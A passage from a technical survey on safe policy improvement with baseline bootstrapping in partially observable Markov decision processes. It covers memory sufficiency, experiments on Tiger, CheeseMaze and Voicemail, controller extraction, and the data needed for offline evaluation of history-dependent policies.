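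In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) show that, under observability, a window model predicts the next observation accurately on average under every policy, including policies with unlimited memory. They then learn a model in which the value of any policy is close to its true value, but they choose their own exploratory policies to collect the data. Counts from a baseline's log average over the histories that the baseline produced, so stability on average is little evidence of stability in windows that the baseline seldom reached.

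The formula for ζ also needs adjusting. With an approximate memory, the distribution of a triple's samples can vary with the earlier history by up to ε_p in total variation, so the estimated probabilities can stay wrong by that much however long the log is.

The analyst also needs a value for α, ω or d, all of which refer to hidden states. A log of observations, actions and rewards does not generally determine these values, because different hidden processes can produce the same log. The limit on b must therefore come from knowledge of the system, such as measured failure rates or a calibration of the gauge.

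## Experiments with too little memory and with more

At ordinary sample sizes, the bound on lost performance is too loose to show that a new policy is safe, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Simão and colleagues tested it on three small POMDPs that they could simulate, which let them measure each new policy's actual performance.

### Three test problems

In CheeseMaze, an agent starts at a random place in a maze and moves in the four compass directions. It perceives only which sides of its current cell have a wall, so some cells look the same. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01.

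Tiger is the problem with two doors described earlier, with the same rewards of 10 and −100 for opening them. Listening costs 1.

In Voicemail, a user has listened to a message and wants to either keep or delete it. The machine can save the message, delete it or ask the user, whose answer is unreliable. The reward is −1 for asking, 5 for the right choice, −10 for saving an unwanted message and −20 for deleting a wanted one.

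For k = 2, CheeseMaze almost satisfies the assumption that every long history is bisimilar to a short one. The exceptions are histories in which the same observation repeats. Tiger and Voicemail violate the assumption for every k.

### How the tests worked

The baselines remember the last k observations, with k = 1 or 2. Simão and colleagues trained them by Q-learning for 5,000 runs, then randomized the baselines' choices so that the logs would contain a variety of actions. Each action's probability is proportional to e^(τQ), where Q is its learned value and τ is a constant. (The printed formula has −τQ, which would favor the worst actions and is presumably a misprint.) In Tiger, τ is 0.05, so an action worth 10 more than another is only 1.65 times as likely.

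For each problem and baseline, Simão and colleagues generated 500 datasets at each of 13 sizes, from 1 run to 10,000. They computed new policies from each dataset with SPIBB, using nine count thresholds from 5 to 100, and with unconstrained optimization of the estimated model, which they call Basic RL. The new policies remember either as many observations as the baseline or one more. They then estimated each new policy's performance from 10,000 simulated runs.

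An average over 500 policies is a poor measure of safety, so they also report the averages of the worst 10% and the worst 1%. The worst 1% is only five policies, which makes its average a demanding measure, since a guarantee with δ = 0.05 would allow about 25 failures in 500.

### Results

Basic RL often did much worse than the baseline on all three problems. With smaller datasets, even its average fell below the baseline. In Tiger and Voicemail, its worst 10% and 1% of results were often too low to fit on the published graphs.

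SPIBB did better, but its reliability depended on the memory:

| Problem | Baseline's memory | New policy's memory | SPIBB compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseMaze | 2 | 2 | Reliably better; at a threshold of 5, only the worst 1% fell below |
| Tiger and Voicemail | 2 | 2 | Slightly unreliable at low thresholds |
| Tiger and Voicemail | 2 | 3 | More reliable |
| Voicemail | 1 | 1 | Worse even with ample data, at thresholds of both 5 and 50 |
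| Voicemail | 1 | 2 | Reliably better at a threshold of 50 |
| Tiger | 1 | 2 | Reliably better |

Simão and colleagues conclude that SPIBB is reliable when their assumption holds. The CheeseMaze results support this, but CheeseMaze is a single problem and only nearly satisfies the assumption. The Voicemail result is more informative because neither more data nor a higher threshold could fix the method's failure there.

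### An error that a higher threshold can fix

Tiger shows why the threshold is useful. When hints are right 85% of the time, opening the more promising door after a single hint has an expected reward of −6.5. But if the log contains only six such cases, there is a 38% chance that the tiger was never behind the opened door. The model then predicts a reward of 10 with certainty, and the new policy will open the door.

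A threshold of 5 lets the algorithm act on six samples, while a threshold of 20 requires at least 21, and the chance that none of these involved the tiger is about 3%. The estimate was wrong because of bad luck in a small sample, and a higher threshold makes this less likely.

### An error that no threshold can fix

In a simplified version of Voicemail, the user wants to keep half of all messages and each answer is right 70% of the time. The baseline begins by asking. After every answer, it asks again with probability 0.2 and otherwise acts on the answer. It makes the right choice 70% of the time and asks 1.25 questions on average, so its value is −2.25, ignoring discounting.

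The new policy remembers only the latest answer. In a long log, saving after "keep" earns 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 on average, and deleting after "delete" earns 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. When the baseline asks again after "delete" in the log, the next answer is "keep" 42% of the time. In the model, asking again until the user says "keep" therefore appears better than deleting, with a value of −1.88 instead of −2.5.

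The resulting policy asks until it observes "keep" and then saves the message. Since "keep" always comes eventually, the policy saves every message, including the half that the user wanted to delete. It asks an average of 2.4 questions before saving. The model predicts a value of −1.69, but the true value is −4.88.

The estimate of 0.5 for saving was accurate in the baseline's runs, where 70% of the "keep" answers were correct. Under the new policy, only half of the answers that lead to saving are correct, because the policy ignores all earlier "delete" answers. The same kind of failure occurs with the machine that always looks the same.

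A policy that remembers the last two answers does much better. With enough data, SPIBB learns to save the message if the first answer is "keep" and otherwise to continue asking until two answers in a row agree.

| Policy | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| New policy, latest answer | −1.69 | −4.88 |
| New policy, last two answers | −0.89 | −1.17 |

The model with two answers is still too optimistic because a longer history would change the odds further, but the remaining error is smaller than the improvement.

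The policy that remembers one answer gets worse with more data. In a small log, the baseline has seldom asked again after "delete", so SPIBB copies its behavior and performance stays at −2.25. The log gains about 125 such cases per 1,000 runs. Raising the threshold only delays the harmful change. SPIBB has enough cases to make it after about 50 runs with a threshold of 5, and after about 800 with a threshold of 100.

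Counts measure how far an estimate may be from its long-run average, but not whether that average will still apply once the policy changes. In the loss ζ + 2b, the threshold affects ζ, while b depends on the memory.

An analyst could find the problem in this log by looking one answer further back. In 1,000 runs, the baseline saves about 400 messages right after a first answer of "keep", and 70% of those are correct. It saves about 34 after "delete" followed by "keep", and only half of those are correct. With 34 cases the difference could be due to chance, but with 10,000 runs it would be obvious.

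### When a random policy is better

Simão and colleagues explain the failure in Voicemail differently. The baseline chooses at random, and random choice can partly make up for missing memory. SPIBB removes that randomness once every action has enough samples, and the resulting deterministic policy can be worse than the random one.

In a fully observed MDP, a random policy cannot beat every deterministic one, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. It can when the policy's memory is too short, as with the machine that always looks the same. With a discount factor of 0.95, always running the machine is worth 1 and always servicing it is worth 0. Running it with probability p at every step is worth 20p − 19p², which peaks at 5.26 when p = 0.53. A random policy sometimes services the machine before running it, which a deterministic policy without memory cannot do.

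Sinha and Mahajan give an example with three hidden states in which the agent receives no information at all. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and the other always gives −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed policy takes the second action with probability about 0.39, and both deterministic fixed policies do worse. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) credits the general observation, that a fixed policy that randomizes can outperform every deterministic one, to a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan.

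Either explanation could account for the result in Voicemail. In the simplified version above, the deterministic policy of following the first answer is worth −2.0, which is better than the baseline, so beating the baseline does not require randomness. The model led to the wrong deterministic policy. For the original problem, computing the best deterministic policy with one observation of memory in the true environment would settle the question. If that policy beats the baseline, the model's estimates are at fault. Simão and colleagues do not report this comparison.

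One possible remedy is to keep the new policy random on purpose. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* analyzes learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which could be the baseline. The new action probabilities are then

π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · e^(λQ(x, a)),

where x is the memory state and λ sets how far the policy may move. The result stays random, which the paper describes as a big advantage when memory is short.

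For the machine, the penalty reduces the loss in value but does not eliminate it. Starting from a baseline that runs the machine half the time, λ = 1 raises the probability of running it to 0.62, and the true value falls from 5.25 to 5.09. With λ = 10, the probability is 0.99 and the value is 1.12. The model predicts an improvement in both cases, so its predictions don't help in choosing λ. The penalty also provides no guarantee relative to the baseline.

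*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) presents a method that changes a deterministic policy one stage of the run at a time, and proves that no change lowers performance. The method stops when no change at a single stage can improve the policy. But the proof assumes a known model. To learn from data, the method needs either logs that include the hidden states or new runs after every change, and an ordinary log from a single baseline provides neither.

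### Running the baseline in a larger memory

The experiments suggest that the new policy should have more memory than the baseline. The comparison with the baseline remains valid as long as the larger controller can reproduce the baseline's behavior. This is easy when the memory is a window of recent observations, because a policy that remembers three observations can ignore the oldest and act on the other two.

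For a general controller, let each new memory node be a pair ⟨n, m⟩, where n is the baseline's node and m is whatever the analyst wants to add. The two parts update separately:

⟨n, m⟩ → ⟨η(n, z, a), μ(m, z, a)⟩,

where μ is the update rule for the added part. The baseline's action probabilities ignore m, so they are still ψ(a | n, z). The learner can replay both rules through the logs and then run SPIBB as before. In the simplified Voicemail, m could be the previous answer.

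Longer windows require the data to cover more cases. Each observation added to a window multiplies the number of nodes by |Z| + 1. With the corridor's five observations, windows of one to four steps need 6, 36, 216 and 1,296 nodes. Many of these never occur, but the log's samples are still divided among the rest. If adding an observation splits each node evenly into six, the log must be six times as long to give every action as many samples at each node as before.

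The formula for ζ hardly reflects this drawback, because the number of nodes appears only inside a logarithm. With two observations, three actions and δ = 0.05, going from 3 nodes to 9 raises the error term by only 7% at the same threshold. Adding nodes mainly changes how many actions reach the threshold.

SPIBB handles too much memory better than too little. If the memory is too large, most actions are rare in the data, so the algorithm mostly copies the baseline and the operator gains or loses little. If it is too small, the counts look ample, and the algorithm may make harmful changes that the counts appear to support. A memory that is somewhat too large is therefore the better choice when safety matters more than improvement.

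Adding one observation at a time and checking whether performance improves is an unreliable way to find the right window size. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan describe a T-maze with 2n corridor cells, in which the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. Every policy with a window of up to 2n steps earns 0 on average, while a window of 2n + 1 steps is enough to earn 1. In a corridor of ten cells, an analyst who lengthens the window one step at a time would see no benefit until it reached eleven steps.

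### Adding a clock

A policy's memory can also include a clock that repeats every L steps, which multiplies the number of nodes by L. Sinha and colleagues give an example in which the agent sees only whether the number of its current cell is odd or even. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible value is 10, and the best deterministic policy based on the latest observation achieves 4.02. Adding a three-step clock raises this to 7.48, and a nine-step clock raises it to 9.61. A longer clock is not always better, since a four-step clock gives only 6.18, but a clock whose length is a multiple of another's can do everything the shorter one can.

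A three-step clock is even enough to solve their T-maze at any corridor length, because the agent can store the cue in its timing. If the goal is on one side, the agent sets off at once, and if it is on the other, it first waits one step. In the corridor, it moves on two of every three steps. It therefore reaches the junction at a different point of the clock's cycle in each case and can use the clock to choose which way to turn.

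This trick requires a fixed corridor length and an agent that can wait, so it would fail in the corridor with the cue, where the length is random and the agent can only go forward. SPIBB also will not try waiting at the sign if the baseline never does, because the log then contains no examples of it.

### Extracting a controller from an existing policy

A baseline might be a long table of rules or a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of real numbers that it updates at every step. SPIBB needs a finite set of nodes for its counts, so the analyst must first convert such a baseline into a finite-state controller.

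In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) do this for a policy that they can query. Their algorithm queries the policy's action probabilities for various sequences of observations and builds a controller that reproduces them. It then compares the controller with the policy's full table, adds nodes where they disagree, and repeats until they match. The resulting controller is usually far smaller than the table and performs equally well. Where the table has no entry, or marks its choice as unreliable, other versions of the algorithm use rules of thumb to choose an action, which can improve the policy.

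The exact version is the useful one for safe policy improvement because its controller behaves exactly like the policy that produced the logs. An improved version would be a different policy, and SPIBB's proof requires data from the baseline.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracts controllers in two ways from a recurrent network trained in a simulator. One method builds a tree of recorded runs and merges nodes if the network's later behavior does not differ significantly between them. The other trains a second network to imitate the original, with its memory restricted to a chosen number of nodes.

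On seven problems with between 4,800 and 520,000 states, the imitation method produced controllers with only three nodes and lost little performance. In a maze, the network scored 8.86 and the controller 8.54. In a drone problem, the probability of success fell from 0.61 to 0.58. The loss was larger on some tasks in which one controller had to work in many different environments.

Even a close imitation is not an exact copy, so the difficulty about the source of the logs applies here too. The imitation method also chooses the next memory node at random, so the analyst cannot recover the nodes by replaying the logs.

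Extraction also has a more basic limit, because it finds the memory needed to reproduce the baseline, which may not be enough to predict the environment. The baseline that runs or services the machine at random needs only one node, so even the best extraction method would return just one. The policy computed from the resulting model would still never service the machine.

### Learning the memory from the logs

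One can look in the data for the memory that the environment requires. Most work on this studies regular decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the current node of a finite automaton. The current node is updated after every action and observation. The corridor with the cue is an example of a regular decision process.

Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* that learns the automaton from a log collected by an unknown baseline. The algorithm goes through the runs one step at a time. It treats every combination of current node, action and observation as a candidate node and collects everything that happened afterwards in the runs that reached it. If these continuations do not differ significantly from those of an existing node, the algorithm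 merges the candidate into that node. Otherwise, it creates a new node.

The test works only if the baseline's behavior reveals the differences between nodes. In a T-maze, the two nodes for the middle of the corridor look the same until the agent reaches a reward or returns to the sign. If the baseline walks at random, the probability of any particular path to one of these places shrinks exponentially with the corridor's length. Earlier methods compared the probabilities of particular paths, so they needed enormous amounts of data. Deb and colleagues compare simpler events, such as whether a certain observation appears at any later time.

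On a version of the cheese maze limited to six steps, their method found an automaton with 326 states, and the resulting policy earned 0.81 on average. A standard program for learning automata found one with 669 states, and the policy based on it earned 0.69. Even the smaller automaton is large for such a short task, partly because its states also record the time step.

Sometimes no amount of data can show which model is correct. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records contain many late deliveries but no shipments on the same route right after one. However many records the planner collects this way, they fit a model in which delays persist just as well as one in which they do not.

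Murjani and Patel's algorithm takes two candidate models and a baseline, and checks whether the baseline ever takes an action on which the models disagree. If it never does, the models cannot be told apart from its logs. Given another action to consider, such as shipping right after a delay, the algorithm can find where taking it would tell the models apart. The condition that earlier offline methods rely on to distinguish nodes failed in three of the four test environments, and adding the missing experiment restored it each time.

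For SPIBB, this kind of ambiguity is less harmful than it seems. If two models agree on everything that can happen under the baseline, they also agree on the value of any policy that takes only actions the baseline might take in the same situation. SPIBB computes only such policies, because an action missing from the log keeps its baseline probability, which is zero if the baseline never takes it. The failure in the simplified Voicemail had a different cause. The log contained the evidence, but the model's memory was too short to use it.

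### Which methods protect the baseline

When the model is known, an analyst can also verify a controller directly. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds controllers from the recommendations of a planning program, then calculates whether the probability of avoiding all bad states exceeds a chosen threshold. If it does not, the method uses the failed runs to correct the controller. When there are several candidate models, *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) optimizes a controller for the worst of them.

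These methods offer quite different assurances:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simão and colleagues | Logs, the baseline and a sufficient memory | Performance at most ζ below the baseline, with probability 1 − δ |
| Deb and colleagues | Logs that cover an optimal policy and distinguish all nodes | Performance at most ε below the optimum, with probability 1 − δ |
| Bork and colleagues, exact version | A complete table of the policy | The same behavior as the policy |
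| Hudák and colleagues | The full model | The exact value of the controller |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | The full model | A probability of staying safe above a chosen threshold |
| *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* | The full model | No change lowers performance |

Only Simão and colleagues' method aims to provide a guarantee relative to the baseline using logs alone. The result by Deb and colleagues also implies such a guarantee, because a policy within ε of the optimum is at most ε worse than the baseline. But it requires data on everything an optimal policy would do, and if the data fall short, their algorithm has no baseline to fall back on. With a full model, the analyst can calculate and compare the values of both policies without estimating them from data.

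One could also combine the two offline methods. The analyst would learn an automaton from one half of the logs, add its nodes to the baseline's, and run SPIBB on the other half. If SPIBB reused the first half, any chance patterns the automaton had fitted would look real. The guarantee would still require the learned memory to be sufficient, but the policy would keep copying the baseline wherever the new nodes had few samples.

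## How much data histories require

A memory that is too short can make baseline bootstrapping harmful. An alternative is to treat each full history as a state. The resulting history MDP is exact for every POMDP and every baseline, but it needs a lot of data. Some assumptions about the environment and the policies reduce that amount, but others that seem sufficient do not.

### Histories do not repeat

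In a fully observed environment, an offline learner can combine parts of different runs, which researchers call trajectory stitching. Suppose one logged run goes from A to B and then fails, while another goes from C to B and then succeeds. Both contain B, so the learner can infer that an agent starting at A can also succeed, although no logged run shows this. If the learner treats each history as a state, the two runs have no state in common, because "A, then B" and "C, then B" are different histories.

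Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, derive a bound that shows the cost. They analyze pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of an action when the data contain few samples of it. For episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and N samples, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most about

√( C∗ |ℋ| H³ / N ) + C∗ |ℋ| H² / N,

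leaving out constants and logarithms. Here |ℋ| is the number of possible histories. C∗ is the largest ratio, over all histories and actions, between how often the optimal policy produces them and how often they occur in the logs.

The number of histories grows exponentially with H. With two observations and two actions, there are about 700,000 histories of up to ten steps. To bring the first term down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, the learner needs about 700 million samples, multiplied by C∗. Hong and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions, because a learner can only guess what to do after a history it has never seen. (In safe policy improvement, it can copy the baseline instead.)

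Their remedy is to group similar histories. They measure the distance between two histories by

d(h₁, h₂) = |r(h₁) − r(h₂)| + W₁( P(· | h₁), P(· | h₂) ),

where r and P are the expected reward and the probabilities of the next history under the optimal policy. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A neural network learns to approximate d, and histories within ε of each other become one state. The number of groups then replaces |ℋ| in the bound, which gains a term 2H(ε + e), where e is the largest error in the learned distances. With 20 groups, the 700 million samples become 20,000.

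However, the bound still includes C∗, which Hong and colleagues define over complete histories. If the logger chooses between two actions at random, C∗ can reach 2^H, or 1,024 for ten steps. The distance is also defined only with respect to the optimal policy. Two histories can have the same future under the optimal policy but different futures under the baseline, so the grouped model may misjudge the baseline. This matters for a guarantee relative to the baseline.

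In practice, the algorithm uses an estimated model and its current policy in place of the true model and the optimal policy. Hong and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In a grid task, the agent's first moves determine whether the goal lies in a safe corner or one surrounded by lava. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, often took a wrong turn at the start, and adding the distance objective corrected this. In a first-person 3D maze, the objective raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.71, and from 0.43 to 0.58 when the agent started in the farthest room. The first increase is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.14.

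In the word game Wordle, the score hardly changed, from −2.21 to −2.19. Ordinary training had already reduced the distance error in that game without the extra objective. The bound is therefore a worst case, and a network may learn a useful grouping by itself. But the experiments compare average scores and do not measure how often a new policy does worse than the one that produced the data.

### Coverage and revealing

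Off-policy evaluation is a narrower problem than learning a policy. It estimates the performance of one given policy, the target, from the logs of another. If there is too little data for this, there is also too little to choose freely among new policies.

Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, ask when the required number of episodes grows only polynomially with H. Their learner has a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, and it knows the logger's action probabilities. They use three conditions:

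- **Action coverage.** After every history, the logger takes every action with probability at least 1/C_A.
- **Belief coverage.** At every step before the last, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[b bᵀ] is at least 1/C_B. The average is over logged histories, and b is the belief after each of them, before the next observation.
- **Revealing.** What the log records from the current step onward carries information about the current hidden state.

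Belief coverage fails if all histories lead to the same belief. With two hidden states and a belief that is always 50–50, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. If half the histories give the first state a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.32 and C_B is about 3.1.

For revealing, let U be the matrix of probabilities of each possible future, given each hidden state, while the logger is acting. The condition is

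‖ (Uᵀ D⁻¹ U)⁻¹ ‖₁ ≤ C_R,

where D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of U, and the norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. The strict version, single-step revealing, uses only the current observation. A gauge that shows which of two conditions a machine is in with 80% accuracy gives C_R = 2.8, a perfect gauge gives 1, and a useless gauge gives no finite value.

Multi-step revealing uses the whole future, including the baseline's logged actions. In the corridor with the cue, the observation at the junction doesn't show which side was cued, so single-step revealing fails. But the baseline remembers the cue and then turns to the cued side 90% of the time, and this turn alone lowers C_R to about 1.6.

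Zhang and Jiang sort the possible cases by the memory of the two policies and the kind of revealing. Model-free methods can look up the target's action probabilities only after histories that occur in the log, while model-based methods can do so after any history. The table shows which methods need only polynomial data:

| Logger | Target | Single-step revealing | Multi-step revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
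| Memoryless | Memoryless | Both | Both |
| Memoryless | Uses history | Model-based only | Model-based only |
| Uses history | Uses history | Model-based only | Open in 2025 |

A simple example shows why model-free methods fail. An agent goes left or right H times, and only the last move matters, with a reward of 1 for left. The logging policy moves at random. Two target policies go left on every move before the last, then one goes left and the other right, so their values are 1 and 0. They agree after every history that contains a right move. They can therefore be told apart from the log only if it contains an episode in which every move before the last is left, and the probability of such an episode shrinks as 2^−H. A method that can query the target policy after any history solves this problem without data, because the environment is fully known. Safe policy improvement can also do this,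 since it computes the new policy itself.

The model-based method discards all candidate models that violate the revealing condition, picks the one that gives the log the highest probability, and calculates the target's value in it. With n episodes and |ℳ| candidates, the error is at most of the order of

H² C_R² C_A C_B √( ln(|ℳ|/δ) / n ).

The product C_A C_B covers any target. Zhang and Jiang also give a sharper factor that depends on the target and equals 1 when the target is the logger.

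The candidate models must also have the right kind of hidden state. In another example, the true environment has a single state at each step before the last, but the candidates use the whole sequence of past actions as the state. One candidate reproduces the true environment's observations exactly. Another differs from it only after an unbroken run of right moves, so the learner again needs about 2^H episodes to tell the two candidates apart.

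### A log that rarely contains the decisive path

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the open case was hard. In September 2026, Jajoo proved it, using the environment with two identical-looking lanes.

The two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if it continues straight ahead at the first step, lane 0 in the first environment and lane 1 in the second. Later, continuing keeps the agent in its lane, the upper gate puts it in lane 0 and the lower gate puts it in lane 1. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in the first environment and 3/4 in the second.

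The logger chooses each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. After that, it acts on one of three memory labels:

| Memory label | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate so far | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was upper | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was lower | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

All three conditions hold with constants that do not depend on H. Every action has probability at least 1/6, so C_A = 6. Both lanes are common, so C_B = 3. The logger tends to repeat its last gate, so its next action indicates the current lane, and C_R is at most 35/9 (about 3.9).

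But once the agent has used a gate, its lane no longer depends on the first transition, which is the only difference between the environments. An episode is informative only if the agent never uses a gate, and the probability of this is

p = (1/3) · (2/3)^(H−2).

An informative episode ends in a single reward that points to the correct environment 75% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of logged episodes is therefore only p · (ln 3)/2, and this limits how well any method can tell them apart. The best estimator ignores all episodes with a gate and takes a majority vote among the final rewards of the rest. Jajoo calculates how many episodes it needs to estimate the target's value to within 1/8 with 90% probability:

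| Horizon H | Informative episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

At each horizon, the required log contains about 6.4 informative episodes on average. In simulations with logs of these sizes, the estimator failed in 8.6% to 10.2% of cases, as predicted. Seven episodes would be enough at any horizon if the operator ran the target policy instead, and four would be enough if the log showed the lane at the second step.

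*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently proves that the required number of episodes can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the observations alone, without the logged actions, reveal the hidden state. This answers the objection that these lanes are invisible until the end and that only the logger's habits reveal them. The logger preserves the decisive information with probability 1/4 at each step, so the required number of episodes grows as 4^(H−1) for H steps. With 11 steps and 200,000 episodes, every estimator misses the target's value by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two candidate environments.

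Luo and colleagues also calculate what a few extra measurements would achieve. Suppose a sensor with an unknown bias can read the hidden state once, early in an episode. Readings taken before a reset contain the decisive information mixed with the bias. Readings taken just after a reset contain none of it, but they reveal the bias, because the distribution of the state after a reset is known. If the operator takes the two kinds of reading in shares u and v of all episodes, an error of ε requires a number of episodes of the order of

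1 / ( ε² [ 4^−(H−1) + uv/(u + v) ] ).

With only one of the two kinds, the second term is 0 and the data requirement stays exponential in the horizon. If each kind covers a tenth of the episodes, the term is 0.05 and the requirement no longer grows with the horizon.

### Adding the logger's memory to the state

The revealing condition averages over all the histories that lead to a hidden state, but Jajoo's logger can act differently in the same lane, depending on whether the agent has used a gate. As in the corridor, adding the memory label to the state solves this problem by making the logger memoryless in the enlarged model. Zhang and Jiang's positive result for memoryless loggers would then apply if the three conditions held there, but they do not hold with moderate constants. "No gate so far" is now a separate state, which the log reaches at step h with probability (1/3)(2/3)^(h−2). Jajoo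 shows that C_B is at least the inverse of this probability, which is about 15,000 at step 23, compared with 3 before the memory label was added.

Both models use the same log. The smaller model groups all visits to the lane together, so frequent visits through the gates hid how rarely the agent got there by continuing. The larger model separates the two cases and shows that the log has too little data on the second, which only new data can correct.

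The gap can also appear in the revealing condition. Luo and colleagues construct a variant in which, once the logger's memory is added to the state, C_B stays below 400 at every horizon but C_R grows as 4^L, where L is the number of steps left. An analyst who checks only one of the two conditions could therefore miss the problem.

### Treating similar beliefs alike

Evaluation becomes feasible again under assumptions that link histories to each other. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) divides the set of possible beliefs into small cells and requires the log to cover the cells instead of the histories. With two hidden states, ten cells are enough to place every belief within an L1 distance of 0.1 of a cell's center, whereas two observations and two actions produce about a trillion different 20-step histories. The number of cells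 does not depend on episode length, although it can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states.

This works if similar beliefs lead to similar behavior and similar values. Zhu and Lu assume that, for all beliefs b₁ and b₂,

‖π(b₁) − π(b₂)‖₁ ≤ L_π ‖b₁ − b₂‖₁ and |V(b₁) − V(b₂)| ≤ L_V ‖b₁ − b₂‖₁.

The functions the learner uses to approximate values must be smooth in the same sense. If the beliefs also lie in a low-dimensional space and coverage worsens only slowly as the cells shrink, the error falls as n^(−1/8) up to logarithmic factors, where n is the amount of data. This rate is polynomial but slow, since halving the error takes 256 times as much data. The method also needs two independent continuations from the same belief, which an ordinary log does not provide.

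Zhu and Lu's second result avoids this requirement. It uses future-dependent value functions, which estimate a hidden state's value from the observations and actions that follow it, and it assumes fast forgetting. This means that for any ε there is a window length T such that, under both the logging and target policies, two histories with the same last T steps give action probabilities within L_π ε of each other. The learner's value functions must similarly depend little on older steps. The log then has to cover only windows of length T, not complete histories. If T grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, and coverage again worsens slowly, the error falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

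Zhu and Lu first derive this result by also assuming filter stability, then show that the assumption is unnecessary. Their method only needs the policies and value functions to depend less and less on events as they recede into the past. Neither the corridor's baseline nor Jajoo's logger meets this condition, because both can act on arbitrarily old events.

The smoothness assumption is also hard to verify without knowing the environment. In one of Jajoo's environments, continuing at the first step leads to the same belief as the upper gate, and in the other it leads to the same belief as the lower gate. A smooth value function must treat histories with the same belief alike, so an analyst needs to know the true environment to choose a suitable set of functions, but cannot identify it from the log.

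### Losing improvement instead of safety

None of these papers analyzes safe policy improvement, so the following is an inference from their results. Poor coverage makes it impossible to evaluate an arbitrary new policy. With baseline bootstrapping, poor coverage mainly limits improvement, because the algorithm keeps the baseline's action probabilities where data are scarce.

If Jajoo's logger is the baseline, the horizon is 24 and the log has 1,000 episodes, the chance that no episode is informative is about 96%. Any estimate of the value of always continuing therefore fails at least 47.8% of the time in one of the environments, which is barely better than chance.

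We now run SPIBB on the same log with a count threshold of 20, using the memory label and the step number as the state. At the last decision, the label is "upper" in about 500 episodes, and the logger chose the lower gate in about 83 of them. This is enough for the algorithm to learn that the lower gate leads to a reward 75% of the time. The baseline earns about 0.5, and the new policy earns about 0.75, the highest possible value in either environment. The algorithm needs no information about where continuing leads.

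The uncertainty that remains is small for every policy that SPIBB can return. The two environments differ only in episodes without a gate, so for any policy π,

|ρ(π, M₀) − ρ(π, M₁)| = ½ · Pr(π never uses a gate).

The difference is 0.5 for the policy that always continues. In histories with no earlier gate, each gate has fewer than 17 expected samples from the fifth step on, so SPIBB treats the gates as rare actions. The new policy must then use a gate with probability at least 1/3 at every step, as the baseline does. It avoids all gates in at most about one episode in 2,200, so the difference for SPIBB is at most about 0.0002.

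Unconstrained optimization has no such protection. If a single logged episode continues to the end and happens to receive the reward, the value of continuing in the estimated model is 1. The optimized policy then always continues, and in one of the two environments its performance drops from about 0.5 to 0.25.

SPIBB's caution prevents it from finding some improvements. The log of 1,000 episodes would probably contain no episode without a gate, so SPIBB would still achieve only about 0.75 even if every such episode ended with a guaranteed reward of 1.

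Using complete histories as states has a similar effect. In the corridor with the cue, with 1,000 runs and a threshold of 20, SPIBB removes all the baseline's wrong turns if it uses the three memory nodes. With complete histories, it has about 25 examples of a wrong turn after each sign followed by exactly one blank stretch, but only 12 or 13 after two blank stretches, and fewer after more. It can therefore correct wrong turns only in the half of the runs that have a single blank stretch, and the value rises from 0.9 to 0.95 instead of 1.0. In longer tasks with more varied observations, nearly every history is rare, so the algorithm returns almost the baseline policy.

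This protection still requires a sufficient memory, and it does not tighten the proven bound. The operator would have to try the unfamiliar actions in the real system to find an improvement that the log does not contain. In Jajoo's example this takes only seven episodes, but performance is not guaranteed to stay near the baseline's during them.

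## Guarantees from importance sampling and from worst-case planning

Baseline bootstrapping evaluates new policies with an estimated model, so its evaluations can be wrong if the memory is too short, however long the log is. Importance sampling needs no model of the environment. It reweights the returns in the log to estimate how a new policy would have performed, so the operator can test the policy before using it. Worst-case planning starts from a set of possible models and searches for a policy that performs acceptably in all of them.

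### Why the hidden dynamics cancel

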